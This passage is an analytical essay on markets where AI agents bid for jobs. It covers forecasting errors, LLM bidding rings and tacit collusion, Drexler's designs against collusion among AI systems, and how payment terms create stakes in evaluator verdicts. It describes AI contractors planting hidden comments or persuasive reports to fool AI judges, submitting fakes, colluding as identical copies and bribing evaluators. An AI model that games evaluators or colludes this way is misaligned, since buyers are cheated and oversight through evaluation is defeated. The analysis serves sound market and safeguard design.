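Fradkin and Krishnan also let the six models bid against each other on 50 of the tasks. The operator paid the running costs and chose a winner by weighing each model's stated chance of success, asking price and expected cost. If the first model failed, another could try. The models solved 29 tasks in the first run and 23 in a second run under the same conditions. In the second, Gemini bid aggressively, won more often and did poor work, which kept better-suited models from getting the jobs. When GPT-5.2-pro assigned the tasks directly, the models solved 27. Since two runs of the same market differed by six tasks, we can't tell from these figures whether bidding or central assignment works better.

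Telling a model about its past record helps somewhat. When Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model its success rate and usual errors on other tasks, the forecasts improved, and the models solved 28 of the 50 tasks in the market. But in the auctions against a random maximum price, average profit hardly changed, going from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task. The models estimated their average ability more accurately but still didn't predict very well which tasks they would fail.

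The buyer can also correct the forecasts itself. In *Agora*, Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026) ran auctions that rewarded high confidence and low cost, using pairs of models such as Grok 4.1 and gpt-oss-20b, or Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-14B. When the auction used the models' confidence uncorrected, it did worse than the best single model on four of five benchmarks. On MathVision, a set of math problems with pictures, the auction scored 49.3% and the best single model scored 53.3%.

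Zhou and colleagues then adjusted each model's stated confidence based on how often such statements had been right on other problems. With this correction, the auction beat the best single model on all five benchmarks, though by only 0.2 percentage points on one of them. Nobody paid the models, so the experiment didn't measure surplus. But it suggests that a buyer who uses good records to correct for overconfidence, rather than simply taking the lowest bid, could avoid hiring an overconfident contractor at a price the contractor will regret.

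Another possible solution is to have bidders estimate less. *Markets, Not Planners* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses reverse auctions in which a contractor can subcontract parts of a job. According to Gemp and colleagues, a single central model estimates what each task is worth, and the contractors estimate only their own costs. This removes one source of error from the bids. But judging by the token forecasts in *MarketBench*, the models made their largest errors when estimating costs.

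Some models also bid imprecisely even when they know exactly what a task is worth. In a second-price auction, a bidder does best to bid its true value. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) told each agent its value and ran 30 auctions with each of two models. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value of 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

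The bidder with the highest value still won every auction. Even a bid of 75 was enough against rivals with values of 40 and 65, but a rival with a value of 85 could have beaten it. When the top two values are close, a small bidding error can change the winner, so errors matter most where competition should squeeze surplus hardest.

Newer models have replaced most of those tested and may forecast and bid better. Owners can also train agents for these tasks, as Gemp and colleagues did, and an owner that keeps losing money has reason to do so. Forecasting errors may be a temporary obstacle to competitive pricing, but collusion could become a larger one as agents improve.

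### How a bidding ring restores surplus

A bidding ring is a group of contractors that agree not to compete with each other. Suppose again that contractors A, B and C have costs of 60, 70 and 85, and that the buyer pays on delivery and will pay at most 100. In a competitive second-price auction, A keeps 10, as before. If B agrees to stay out, A receives C's bid of 85 and keeps 25. If C also stays out, A receives the full 100 and keeps 40. A can share the gain with the others in return for their cooperation.

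A bidding ring is easy to sustain in a second-price auction because its members gain nothing by breaking the agreement. A still bids 60, so B could win only by bidding less than that, and it would then receive 60 for a job that costs it 70.

In a first-price auction, A has to raise its own bid to benefit. If only A and B have an agreement, A might bid 84 to stay just below C, for a profit of 24. But B could then bid 83 and make 13. To keep B loyal, A would have to pay it at least 13, leaving A with at most 11. Without the agreement, A could have bid 69, just below B's cost, and kept 9, so the agreement earns A at most 2 more.

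That is an advantage of the first-price format used in the new escrow markets. But these markets are designed for many small jobs, and repetition makes a ring easier to sustain. B may accept losing today if its turn comes tomorrow, and may fear that cheating would start a price war. When payments go through contracts on a public blockchain, ring members can also see who took which job and at what price.

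AI bidders may keep prices high without agreeing to do so. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market with a few sellers. The agents' instructions didn't mention collusion, yet prices settled above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. The agents seemed to keep prices high partly to avoid a price war. The results were similar in auctions.

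The finding shows that a buyer can't rule out collusion by checking the bidders' instructions or searching their messages for an agreement, though GPT-4 is now an old model and a market with only a few sellers favours high prices. The experiments by Gemp and colleagues don't show whether bidding agents would collude. Their agents considered only the profit from the current sale, so threats or promises about later sales couldn't influence them, and the paper leaves collusion to future work.

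### Can buyers make collusion fragile?

Drexler, who proposed markets for computing with Miller in 1988, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that people can design systems of many AIs in which collusion is a losing strategy. His main concern is that highly capable AI systems might work together to deceive people. He says collusion is easiest among a few similar actors that can communicate freely, make repeated decisions and observe each other's behaviour. It is much harder among many different systems with conflicting goals and limited communication, especially if a single defector can ruin the plan.

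A price-fixing ring is vulnerable to defectors in the same way. In the example, A can charge 100 only if both B and C cooperate, and a single newcomer with a cost of 65 would end the arrangement. A market operator can make newcomers more likely by keeping entry costs low. The operator can also collect sealed bids and publish as little as possible about past auctions, so that members of a ring can't tell who cheated.

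Other features of agent markets favour collusion. Contractors meet repeatedly, often run on the same few models and may be able to send each other messages. Drexler suggests using fixed models with no memory of earlier problems. An organisation can do this with its own AI systems, but in a procurement market the contractors' owners decide what their agents remember. An owner that profits from high prices has no reason to erase that memory.

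Critics have also questioned whether Drexler's conditions would hold for very capable systems. If all the agents would gain by cooperating, they may find a way to do it that the designers missed. They might not even need to communicate, since each could predict how the others reason and cooperate only with those it expects to cooperate in return. Some critics accept that large and carefully designed groups could resist collusion but expect that two highly capable agents would almost certainly collude. Others doubt that anyone can restrict communication between agents that work over the internet.

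Copies of the same model are an especially difficult case. Suppose two copies each have a cost of 60 and the buyer will pay at most 100. In standard theory, each copy undercuts the other until the price reaches 60. But each might instead reason that the other, being identical, will make the same choice, so undercutting gains nothing. If both bid 100, each has an even chance of the job and an expected surplus of 20. No one knows of a reliable way to train this kind of reasoning out of a model.

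With the same pair of copies, the winner could therefore earn no surplus or receive the most the buyer is willing to pay. Chang and colleagues got competitive bids from clones, but they had trained each small network to maximise its own profit from one sale at a time. That result becomes less reliable as bidders understand more about each other.

Drexler claims that some arrangements prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that don't prevent it do not refute him. A buyer that can find out which model each contractor uses could count all the agents on one model as a single bidder and require bids from agents on other models. However, more diverse bidders will usually have more varied costs, so the winner's surplus will be larger even without collusion. The buyer would accept a somewhat higher competitive price as protection against collusion, which would raise the price much more.

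A bidder that the ring can't recruit would also help. The platform's own model, which Trivedi and colleagues would use to set a reserve price, could be that bidder. If the buyer in the example could have the job done in-house for 80, A, B and C together could charge no more than 80, and A's surplus would be at most 20 instead of 40.

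## If a contractor expects no profit, does it still gain from a good verdict?

Suppose the bidding works as it should in theory. The contractors know their costs and their chances of passing, nobody colludes, and the two best bidders are so alike that the winner expects no profit. For the job that costs 60, where honest work passes with probability 0.8, the winner then asks for the break-even price of 75, which the buyer pays only if the work passes.

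At a price of 75, the contractor makes 15 if the work passes and loses 60 if it fails, so its expected profit is zero. But it has already spent the 60 by the time the evaluator gives its verdict, so it still gains the full 75 from a good one.

A contractor without rivals might charge 100 for the same job, which would give it an expected profit of 20 and a stake of 100. Competition eliminates the expected profit but reduces the stake by only a quarter, to 75.

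Suppose that a hidden comment in the code would raise the chance of a pass from 0.8 to 0.9. The extra 0.1 is worth 10 at a price of 100 and 7.5 at a price of 75. A contractor that cares only about money uses the trick whenever it costs less than it is worth, so it would use a trick that costs 5 at either price and one that costs 12 at neither. Competition deters only tricks that cost between 7.5 and 10.

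The cost of a trick includes the work of preparing it and whatever the contractor expects to lose if the buyer finds out. A hidden comment takes only a few tokens to write, so its cost will be well below 7.5 unless the buyer is likely to find it and the contractor would lose a lot as a result.

These figures are for a contractor that adds the distortion to honest work, but a contractor can also skip the work. If it spent 5 on a fake that passed with probability 0.3, it would make 0.3 × 75 − 5 = 17.5 on average. A price of 75 eliminates profit only for a contractor that does the job honestly, so a bidder that plans to cheat can afford to ask for less.

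### How much of the stake competition can remove

When the buyer pays only for work that passes, the price multiplied by the chance of passing has to cover the contractor's cost and its surplus. The price is also the stake, so:

stake = (cost + surplus) / probability of passing

At a price of 100, the cost of 60 accounts for 75 of the stake, and the surplus of 20 accounts for the other 25, which is the only part competition can remove.

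The four-step argument is much stronger when the work is cheap. If the job cost 4 and a contractor without rivals could still charge 100, competition would bring the price and the stake down to 5. The hidden comment would then be worth 0.5 instead of 10. Many jobs for language models may be like this, since running a model for a few minutes can cost far less than the result is worth to the buyer. But if the owner needed another 36 per job to recover the cost of building the agent, the price could not stay below 50 for long, and the stake would be 50 as well.

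The reliability of the evaluation matters too. For a job that costs 60 and a contractor that expects no profit:

| Chance that honest work passes | Price and stake | Value of a distortion that guarantees a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 63.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 75 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 60 |

If good work often fails, the contractor has to charge more for the jobs that pass, so more money depends on each verdict. A distortion can also raise the chance of passing by more. If a buyer fixed its faulty tests and raised the pass rate of honest work from 0.5 to 0.8, the stake would fall by 45, while removing the monopolist's profit in the running example lowered it by 25.

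A contractor that expects no profit also keeps its ordinary reasons to seek a better score. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models an agent that receives a fixed share of the value of its output. The agent chooses which language model to run and how many tokens to use, and the buyer sees only the quality of the result. Extra tokens improve accuracy less as accuracy nears the language model's ceiling, so the agent keeps adding them until its share of the next improvement no longer covers their price.

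Some reasoning models use many tokens before their accuracy rises above zero. Sreenivas and Larson treat these tokens as a fixed cost, which lowers the agent's profit but doesn't change how many more tokens it uses on a given model. Suppose the start-up phase takes 1,000 tokens and each further 1,000 closes 63% of the remaining gap to the accuracy ceiling. Under their equations, an agent given the smallest share that lets it break even uses about 1,150 tokens beyond the start-up phase and reaches 68% of the ceiling. The agent expects no overall profit, but it still works for a higher score because its pay depends on the score.

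In this model, the buyer measures quality correctly, so the agent can raise its score only by doing better work. If the agent could also raise its score by distortion, the same share of the payment would reward the distortion.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted the model to six pairs of openly available language models on mathematics problems and general knowledge questions. They then simulated a buyer and an agent that learned by trial and error, and both settled close to the predicted choices. In the model, the agent may switch abruptly from the better language model to the cheaper one if the buyer pushes the share below a certain level.

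### Penalties, deposits and advances

If the contractor also owes a penalty for failure, as in the simulated auctions that Fradkin and Krishnan ran, the break-even price becomes:

price = (cost + penalty × probability of failing) / probability of passing

Suppose the buyer in the running example adds a penalty of 20 for a fail and keeps the price at 75. The contractor now expects to lose 4 per job, since it pays the penalty a fifth of the time. Its stake rises from 75 to 95, because a fail costs it the penalty as well as the payment.

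A contractor that knows about the penalty in advance will ask for 80. Its expected profit is then zero again, and its stake is 100, the same as the stake of the contractor without rivals when there was no penalty.

With the $2 penalty from those auctions, a model with a 0.8 chance of success and token costs of 5 cents would break even at a payment of about 56 cents. Its stake would be the payment plus the penalty, about $2.56, which is more than fifty times its token costs. A forfeited deposit adds to the stake in the same way.

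An advance lowers the contractor's stake in the verdict. If the buyer pays a non-refundable 30 at the start, the contractor needs another 37.5 on passing to break even, and only that second payment depends on the verdict.

| Terms | Received after a pass | Received after a fail | Surplus | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals | 100 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Competition | 75 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Penalty of 20, same price | 75 | −20 | −4 | 95 |
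| Penalty of 20, competition | 80 | −20 | 0 | 100 |
| Advance of 30, competition | 67.5 | 30 | 0 | 37.5 |

One formula covers all five rows:

stake = (cost + surplus − amount received after a fail) / probability of passing

Bidding changes only the surplus. The buyer sets what the contractor receives after a fail, and in the first four rows that amount is zero or less. If the buyer paid the same after a fail as after a pass, the contractor would have no financial stake in the verdict, however large the surplus, but it would also lose its financial reason to take care.

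A penalty may still be worthwhile, because a contractor with 100 at stake has more reason to test its code properly than one with 75 at stake. However, the larger stake also gives it more reason to fool the judge.

### When the verdict decides future work

The four-step argument does work for some verdicts. Suppose the software firm has not yet decided what to do about its payment module and hires an agent to inspect it and report whether it needs a complete rewrite. If the firm goes ahead with the rewrite, the same agent will do it, at a cost to the agent of 60, and the firm will pay on delivery.

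If the price of the rewrite is 60, the agent receives 60 and spends 60 when the firm goes ahead, and receives and spends nothing when the firm drops the plan. It has no financial reason to prefer either answer. If the price is 80, the agent gains 20 when the firm goes ahead. A slanted paragraph that raised the chance of that decision by 0.1 would then be worth 2 to the agent, compared with nothing at a price of 60. The same increase was worth 7.5 for finished work, even though the contractor expected no profit there either.

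The results differ because the agent hasn't yet spent the 60 on the rewrite and will keep it if the firm declines the rewrite. Its stake in the decision therefore equals its surplus on the rewrite. The second step of the argument holds, and competition for the rewrite removes both the surplus and the stake.

The firm might instead pay for the rewrite only if it passes evaluation. The break-even price would then be 75, and the agent would still be indifferent about whether it got the job. But it would have 75 at stake when the evaluator judged the rewrite.

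A verdict can decide several things, and the stake depends on which:

| What the verdict decides | Cost the contractor can still avoid | Stake at zero surplus | Stake at a surplus of 20 per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for finished work, made only after a pass | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| Renewal for another job | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Whether a further project goes ahead | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Whether that project has five parts or one | 60 for each extra part | 0 | 80 |

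Current escrow markets belong in the first row, because approval releases payment for work the contractor has already done. If approval also leads to another job, the contractor's stake is 75 plus any surplus on that job.

The zeros in the other rows assume that the contractor can avoid the full cost, which is often untrue for renewals. Suppose the contractor spent 20 of the 60 before the renewal decision, on adapting the agent to the buyer's systems, and the adaptation is useless elsewhere. Refusing the renewal then saves it only 40, so at a price of 60 it gains 20 from a favourable verdict. It may also have an advantage over rivals that would have to make the same investment. Computing costs can cause the same problem. An owner that rents its computers by the month has already paid for the time, so if the machines would otherwise stand idle, nearly the whole price of an extra job is gain.

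Project size raises a different difficulty. Suppose a rewrite costs 60 to set up and 40 for each part of the module. Three parts then cost 180 in total, so a competitive bidder that expects three parts will ask for 60 per part.

- If the firm orders five parts, the contractor receives 300, spends 260 and makes 40.
- If the firm orders one part, the contractor receives 60, spends 100 and loses 40.

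The contractor's expected surplus was zero, yet it gains 20 from each extra part it talks the firm into ordering. To make the contractor indifferent to the size of the order, the firm would have to pay 60 for the set-up and 40 per part, so that price matched cost at every size. Competitive bidding on a single price per part doesn't achieve this.

### Influence and bribery in organisations

Economists have studied similar problems inside firms. *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (Milgrom, 1988) describes employees who waste working time trying to sway their managers' decisions, because changing jobs is costly and efficient contracts usually don't compensate workers for the effects of decisions made after they are hired.

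If pay did adjust to each decision, a contractor would have no motive to influence the decision. An employee who would accept night shifts for an extra 20 a day has no reason to lobby for or against them if they pay exactly 20 more. Likewise, a contractor has no reason to seek or avoid a further project if the buyer pays exactly what the project costs it.

Where pay can't adjust, Milgrom's remedy is to limit managers' discretion, especially over decisions that greatly affect who gets what but have little effect on the organisation as a whole. A buyer with several equally good contractors could do this by assigning follow-up jobs in a fixed rotation, so that no contractor could win one by flattering the evaluator.

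Bribery gives a more exact measure of what a verdict is worth. In Jean Tirole's 1986 model of a hierarchy, a principal relies on a supervisor to report on an agent, but the supervisor and agent can agree to falsify the report. Laffont and Tirole applied this idea to a regulated monopoly in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988). In their model, the firm corresponds to the contractor, the regulatory agency to the evaluator, and Congress to the buyer.

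The firm's technology is either efficient or inefficient, and at first only the firm knows which. Congress sees the firm's costs but not how hard it works to reduce them. An efficient firm can pose as an inefficient one, use less effort to reach the cost that Congress expects, and keep the difference as a rent. The agency sometimes discovers whether the technology is efficient. It can then prove the truth to Congress or claim that it found nothing, but it can't forge evidence.

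If the agency proves that the firm is efficient, the firm loses its whole rent, so it will pay up to that amount for the agency's silence. An inefficient firm earns no rent whatever the agency reports, so it offers no bribe.

Congress can prevent the bribe by rewarding the agency for reporting. Suppose the rent is 20 and the firm must spend 1.25 to give the agency a benefit worth 1, because bribes are risky and favours are worth less than cash. The firm can then offer the agency a benefit worth at most 16, so Congress must pay at least 16 extra for a report that the firm is efficient. If the rent were 10, the reward would need to be only 8.

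This gives Congress a reason to shrink the rent itself. When the agency has found nothing, Congress asks for less cost-cutting from an inefficient firm, so an efficient firm gains less by posing as inefficient. In return, Congress accepts higher costs whenever the firm is inefficient. Laffont and Tirole call this reducing the stakes, and it is close to the proposal that competition should keep contractors honest. But in their model, the agency reports before the firm does its work. The firm's stake equals its rent for the same reason that the agent's stake in the rewrite equalled its surplus.

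A contractor with no surplus when it signs may still have a stake in the outcome later. Laffont and Tirole briefly consider a firm that signs its contract before it knows its technology and judges the contract by the worst that can happen. The contract is worth nothing to the firm when it signs, but if the technology turns out to be efficient, the firm again has a rent to lose and will pay to protect it.

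The same can happen to the agent that inspects the payment module. Suppose it agrees to do any rewrite for 60 before it has read the code, when the cost is equally likely to be 50 or 70. Its expected surplus is zero. While writing its report, it discovers the true cost. If the cost is 50, it gains 10 from a decision to go ahead, and if the cost is 70, it loses 10. It now has a reason to slant the report for or against the rewrite, depending on the cost. To get an honest report, the firm would have to set the price after the agent had learned the cost, and would then have to find out what that cost was.

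The timing of a bribe also affects how large it can be. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a deal to misreport what the supervisor found from an earlier deal in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. In the running example, a contractor that has finished its work and is waiting for the verdict would pay up to 15 to guarantee a pass, because it has a 0.2 chance of losing 75. If the evaluator has already found a fault, the contractor would pay up to 75. It might also pay close to 75 to buy off the evaluator before starting, because it could then skip the work.

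Congress can counter a bribe by outbidding the firm, because the agency chooses what to report. Rewarding honest reports wouldn't help against a hidden instruction that fools an AI judge, because the judge isn't choosing to side with the contractor. A contractor with a smaller stake in the outcome has less motive to try either.

### Do people lie less when they gain less?

The arithmetic so far assumes a contractor that distorts whenever it gains by doing so. People don't behave this way in experiments, and how much they lie depends surprisingly little on how much they stand to gain.

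In a common experimental design, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives money in proportion to it. Researchers can't tell who lied, so lying carries no risk, but they can compare the group's average report with the average expected from fair dice.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. They scored reports on a scale where 0 is the average payoff if everyone is honest and 1 is the maximum payoff. The average score was 0.234. For a die that pays its face value, this would be an average report of about 4.1, compared with 3.5 if everyone is honest and 6 if everyone claims the maximum.

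The largest possible gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50. When Abeler and colleagues compared different studies, each extra dollar lowered the score by 0.005. When they compared treatments within the same study, each extra dollar raised it by 0.003. Even on the within-study figure, which is more favourable to the case for competition, cutting a $50 gain by a quarter, as competition did to the stake in the running example, would lower the score by only about 0.04. Abeler and colleagues excluded studies in which every report paid the same, so their figures don't cover people with no money to gain, which is the position an agent would be in if its further work were priced at cost.

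New experiments with more than 1,600 participants helped explain the pattern. In one, participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn the high-paying result. When Abeler and colleagues raised the share of high-paying draws from 10% to 60%, the share of participants who lied to get more money rose by almost 30 percentage points. The payoffs had not changed, but a claim to have drawn the high-paying result had become easier to believe. Participants also exaggerated less when the experimenters could see what they had drawn. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

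Higher stakes can even reduce lying. Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021), in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, had 560 participants at a French university open boxes on a screen and report the number in the first box they opened, 20 times each. The researchers recorded every click. The numbers ran from one to six and paid €0.10 to €0.60 in one group, €1 to €6 in another, and €4 to €24 in a third. Participants lied much less in the group with the highest payoffs.

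In the model that Le Maux and colleagues use, a larger claim brings in more money but also makes people worry more about their reputation, and either effect can be stronger. A 2017 experiment by Kajackaite and Gneezy supports this account. According to Le Maux and colleagues, it showed that lying does increase with the payoff once people no longer fear exposure. The experiment contributed 1,303 participants and the $50 payoffs to the pooled data.

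An AI contractor may have no such fear. If its owner trained it purely to make money, it would probably behave more like the contractor in the arithmetic example, which uses every trick that costs less than it brings in. Competition would then deter only the tricks that cost between 7.5 and 10. If the AI had picked up something like the human reluctance to lie, the size of its stake might hardly affect its behavior.

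The die-roll experiments also lack a buyer who relies on the report. *The Truth About Lies*, a meta-analysis by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, combined 565 experiments of four types, of which the sender–receiver game is closer to procurement. In this game, one participant knows which of two options pays the other participant more and sends them a message that may be false. The second participant then chooses an option, which determines what both earn. Le Maux and colleagues report that, in this meta-analysis, larger rewards increased lying in these games but not in games without a second player.

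The total payoff in these games is usually fixed, so the liar's gain is the other player's loss. A buyer that pays 75 for code that only appears to work is in much the same position as the deceived player. The results suggest that a lower price could somewhat affect how often this happens.

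## Do auctions favour bidders who are good at passing evaluations?

A contractor that plans to distort an evaluation can factor the extra income into its bid and ask for a lower price.

In the running example, an honest contractor spends 60, passes with probability 0.8 and breaks even at a price of 75. Suppose a rival does the same work but spends another 5 on a report written to persuade the AI judge, and this raises the rival's chance of passing to 0.9. The rival breaks even at 65 / 0.9, or about 72.2, so it can underbid the honest contractor.

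If no other contractor can write such persuasive reports, the rival wins a second-price auction at the honest contractor's bid of 75 and makes 0.9 × 75 − 65 = 2.5 on average. In a first-price auction, it would bid just under 75 and make nearly as much. If several contractors can write such reports, they bid the price down to 72.2 and make no profit. An honest contractor that matched this price would lose about 2.2 per job, so it would have to write persuasive reports too or leave the market.

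A trick that raises the chance of passing by 0.1 is worth 7.5 to a contractor that has already won at 75. The same trick lowers a contractor's break-even bid if it costs less than 7.5. Any trick that would be profitable after winning at the honest price therefore also helps a contractor win.

This matters mainly because contractors can use tricks to sell worthless work. If they only used tricks to get sound work past a faulty test, it wouldn't matter much, and the buyer would even pay a little less for each approved job. The fake from the previous section cost 5 and passed with probability 0.3, so its seller breaks even at a bid of 5 / 0.3, or about 16.7. A fake that costs 5 can undercut the honest bid of 75 if it passes more than one time in fifteen, so the evaluation would have to reject over 93% of such fakes to keep the honest bid lowest.

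A buyer might be suspicious of a very low price, but a faker whose rivals are all honest doesn't need to bid that low. In a first-price auction, it could bid 74 and make about 17 per job. The price falls to a suspicious level only when several fakers compete with each other.

A contractor with an outside interest can also bid low. If winning is worth 15 to it apart from the pay, perhaps because its owner wants access to the buyer's data, it breaks even at 45 / 0.8 = 56.25. If it gains the 15 only when its work passes, perhaps because it can advertise the success, it breaks even at 60. A good verdict is then worth 60 in pay and 15 in publicity, so competition has lowered the price by 15, but the contractor's total stake is still 75, the same as the honest contractor's.

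The last column of the table adds a penalty of 28 for failing:

| Contractor | Spends | Chance of passing | Break-even bid | With a penalty of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60 | 0.8 | 75 | 82 |
| Honest and more efficient | 54 | 0.8 | 67.5 | 74.5 |
| Adds a persuasive report | 65 | 0.9 | 72.2 | 75.3 |
| Gains 15 from winning | 60 | 0.8 | 56.25 | 63.25 |
| Submits a fake | 5 | 0.3 | 16.7 | 82 |

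Without the penalty, the efficient contractor's bid is the third lowest. A buyer that sees only the bids can't tell whether a low bid comes from efficiency, distortion, an outside interest or underestimating the job.

Penalties favour the contractors most likely to pass, whether or not their work is good. The penalty raises the faker's bid most because the faker fails most often, and the honest contractor can underbid the faker once the penalty is above 28. But the same penalty widens the lead of the contractor with the persuasive report from 2.8 to 6.7, because that contractor fails least often.

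Track records have the same weakness if they consist of past verdicts. The contractor with the persuasive report would have a record of 90%, against 80% for the honest one, and would look both cheaper and more reliable. An owner that tries several versions of an agent and keeps the most profitable one may unintentionally end up with the most persuasive one, without knowing why it earns more.

### When the cheapest work is the worst

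Auctions can favour poor work even if nobody cheats. In *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, Manelli and Vincent (1995) found that the usual auction is often inefficient when suppliers know the quality of what they sell and the buyer does not. They explained in an earlier version (1992) that hiring the lowest bidder typically gets the buyer the lowest quality.

Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, uses essentially the same model. Each supplier's quality is a fixed trait, and better quality costs more to supply. The buyer pays on delivery and may not learn the quality until long afterwards. An AI contractor might be in this position if its costs depended mainly on which language model it ran and faults in its code took months to appear.

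Suppose again that contractors' costs are evenly spread between 50 and 70. A repair that costs the contractor 50 is worth 60 to the buyer, and each extra 1 of cost adds 3 to that value, so a repair that costs 70 is worth 120.

| Bidders | Average cost of the winner | Average value to the buyer | Average price | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.7 | 80 | 63.3 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 54 | 72 | 58 | 14 |
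| 9 | 52 | 66 | 54 | 12 |

More competition lowers the price but makes the buyer worse off, because quality falls faster than the price. The buyer would do better to pick a contractor at random and offer it 70. Every contractor would accept, and the average repair would be worth 90, so the buyer would gain 20 on average. Manelli and Vincent show that in some plausible settings the best method is to make each supplier in turn a take-it-or-leave-it offer until one accepts.

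The result depends on how quickly value rises with cost. When costs are evenly spread, each extra dollar of cost raises the virtual cost by two dollars, because the buyer must also leave more rent to cheaper contractors. The buyer gains from choosing the cheapest contractor if value rises by less than two dollars for each extra dollar of cost, and loses if it rises by more. The ordinary auction therefore remains the better choice for simple jobs, where a cheap model does as well as an expensive one.

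An intermediate solution is a price floor. A "lowball lottery auction" is a second-price auction in which nobody may bid below a set floor. If several contractors bid the floor, the buyer chooses between them by lot. Zhang reports that Lopomo, Persico and Villa showed in 2023 that this auction is best for the buyer when the buyer's gain after rent first rises and then falls as the contractor's cost increases.

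For example, suppose the repair's value rises with cost as before, reaching 90 at a cost of 60, and spending more adds nothing. With four bidders, an ordinary auction gives the buyer an average gain of 13.6. The best floor, about 62.2, raises that to 15.4. The buyer pays more but no longer favours the cheapest work.

Zhang extends this to cases where quality is a concern only in certain price ranges. The buyer bans bids in those ranges, and a contractor that would have bid there rounds up to the next permitted price. Contractors still compete on price outside those ranges. In a few cases, the winner receives less than the second-lowest bid, so that nobody gains by bidding in a lower range just to break a tie.

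A floor is less useful against deliberate cheating. With a floor of 75 in the running example, the honest contractor, the one with the persuasive report, the one with an outside interest and the faker would all bid 75. The honest contractor would win a quarter of the time instead of never. But the faker would make a profit of 17.5 on each job it won, which would attract more fakers. The models behind price floors assume that contractors can't change their quality, and they include no evaluation to fool.

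### Bidders with little to lose

The penalty of 28 keeps the faker out only if the faker can pay it. Contractors that can avoid paying their debts also have an advantage in an auction.

Suppose a contractor learns only after winning whether the job will cost 50 or 90, with equal probability. A contractor that has to finish the job whatever it costs needs a price of 70 to break even on average. Another contractor has put down a deposit of 10 and has nothing else to lose. At a price of 60, it makes 10 if the cost is low, and gives up the job and its deposit if the cost is high. It also breaks even on average, but it underbids the first contractor and abandons half of its jobs. The buyer would need a deposit of at least 20 to remove this advantage.

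Zheng (2001), in *High Bids and Broke Winners*, analysed a similar problem in auctions where the highest bidder buys an item. If the item turns out to be worthless, the winner can declare bankruptcy and lose its whole budget. A bidder that offers more than its budget has to borrow the difference. A small budget is therefore a handicap because borrowing costs money, but it is also an advantage because the bidder has less to lose in a bankruptcy.

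The advantage is greater when interest rates are low enough. The poorest bidder then bids the most and wins, and is also the most likely to go bankrupt. This happens when the interest rate is below the probability that the item is worthless divided by the probability that it isn't. If the item has a 20% chance of being worthless, the threshold is 25%. Above the threshold, richer bidders generally win and bankruptcy is less likely.

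Zheng developed the model to explain a 1996 auction of radio frequencies by the US Federal Communications Commission. The commission let winners pay in instalments at a below-market interest rate. The winning bids came to $10.2 billion, almost three times as much per consumer as in earlier auctions of similar frequencies. Few winners paid, and several went bankrupt. When the commission re-auctioned the returned licences in March 1999, it raised only about $400 million, though most of the bankrupt firms' licences were still held up by court cases.

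In the model, bidders differ only in their budgets, but in a real auction some differences may come from over-optimism instead. Markets for AI agents could still meet the model's main condition. If an owner can easily replace an account that has a bad record or unpaid penalties, the owner risks little beyond the account's deposit.

### Bribing the evaluator

The most developed models of bidding and distortion concern bribes. *Competitive procurement with corruption* (Burguet and Che, 2004) has two firms that each offer a price and a quality, and an evaluator who scores the quality for the buyer. Each firm also offers the evaluator a bribe, which it pays only if it wins. The evaluator can overstate quality up to a limit, and does so for the firm that offers the larger bribe if that would make it win. The firms know each other's costs, and the winner delivers the quality it promised, so the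 only question is who gets the contract and at what price.

Suppose two contractors offer work of the same quality, one at a cost of 60 and the other at a cost of 75, and the evaluator can add up to 10 to a score. With an honest evaluator, the cheaper contractor would win every time at a price of 75. With a corrupt one, the weaker contractor might choose among these offers, each of which just covers its cost after the bribe:

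- a price of 75 and no bribe
- a price of 82 and a bribe of 7
- a price of 89 and a bribe of 14

The offer of 82 beats the offer of 75 because the larger bribe adds 10 to its score and the price is only 7 higher. The offer of 89 beats the offer of 82 for the same reason. But the offer of 75 beats the offer of 89, because a bonus of 10 doesn't make up for a price difference of 14. As in rock-paper-scissors, no offer beats both of the others, so a contractor that picks its offer at random is hard to beat.

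The stronger contractor could still guarantee a win by asking for 65, for a profit of 5. In equilibrium it asks for more, loses a quarter of the auctions, and earns 11.25 on average. The buyer pays about 86 on average instead of 75. That increase of just over 11 is more than the average bribe of 10, because the weaker contractor sometimes does the work at a higher cost and both contractors have less reason to cut their prices.

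The stronger contractor sometimes loses once the evaluator can add more than a third of that contractor's advantage to a score. In this example, the two costs differ by 15, so the threshold is 5. Below that threshold, corruption helps the buyer. If the evaluator could add only 4, the stronger contractor would always win, but it would have to cut its price from 75 to 71 to be safe from its rival's bribe.

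Close competition makes a corrupt evaluator more harmful. If the two contractors' costs were 60 and 63, the buyer would pay 63 in an honest auction. With an evaluator who could add 10, the buyer would pay about 81 on average, and the better contractor would win only 55% of the time. Burguet and Che show that their main result usually also holds with more than two firms if several have similar costs.

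They advise the buyer to give quality less weight relative to price, which limits what the evaluator can sell. The buyer also shouldn't try to cancel out the better firm's advantage, and may even have to handicap the weaker firm. The better firm then always wins, but it delivers less than ideal quality and keeps some profit. This advice conflicts with the lesson of Manelli and Vincent's model, in which competing on price alone gives the buyer poor work. A buyer with an unreliable evaluator has to decide whether bought scores or poor work is the greater risk.

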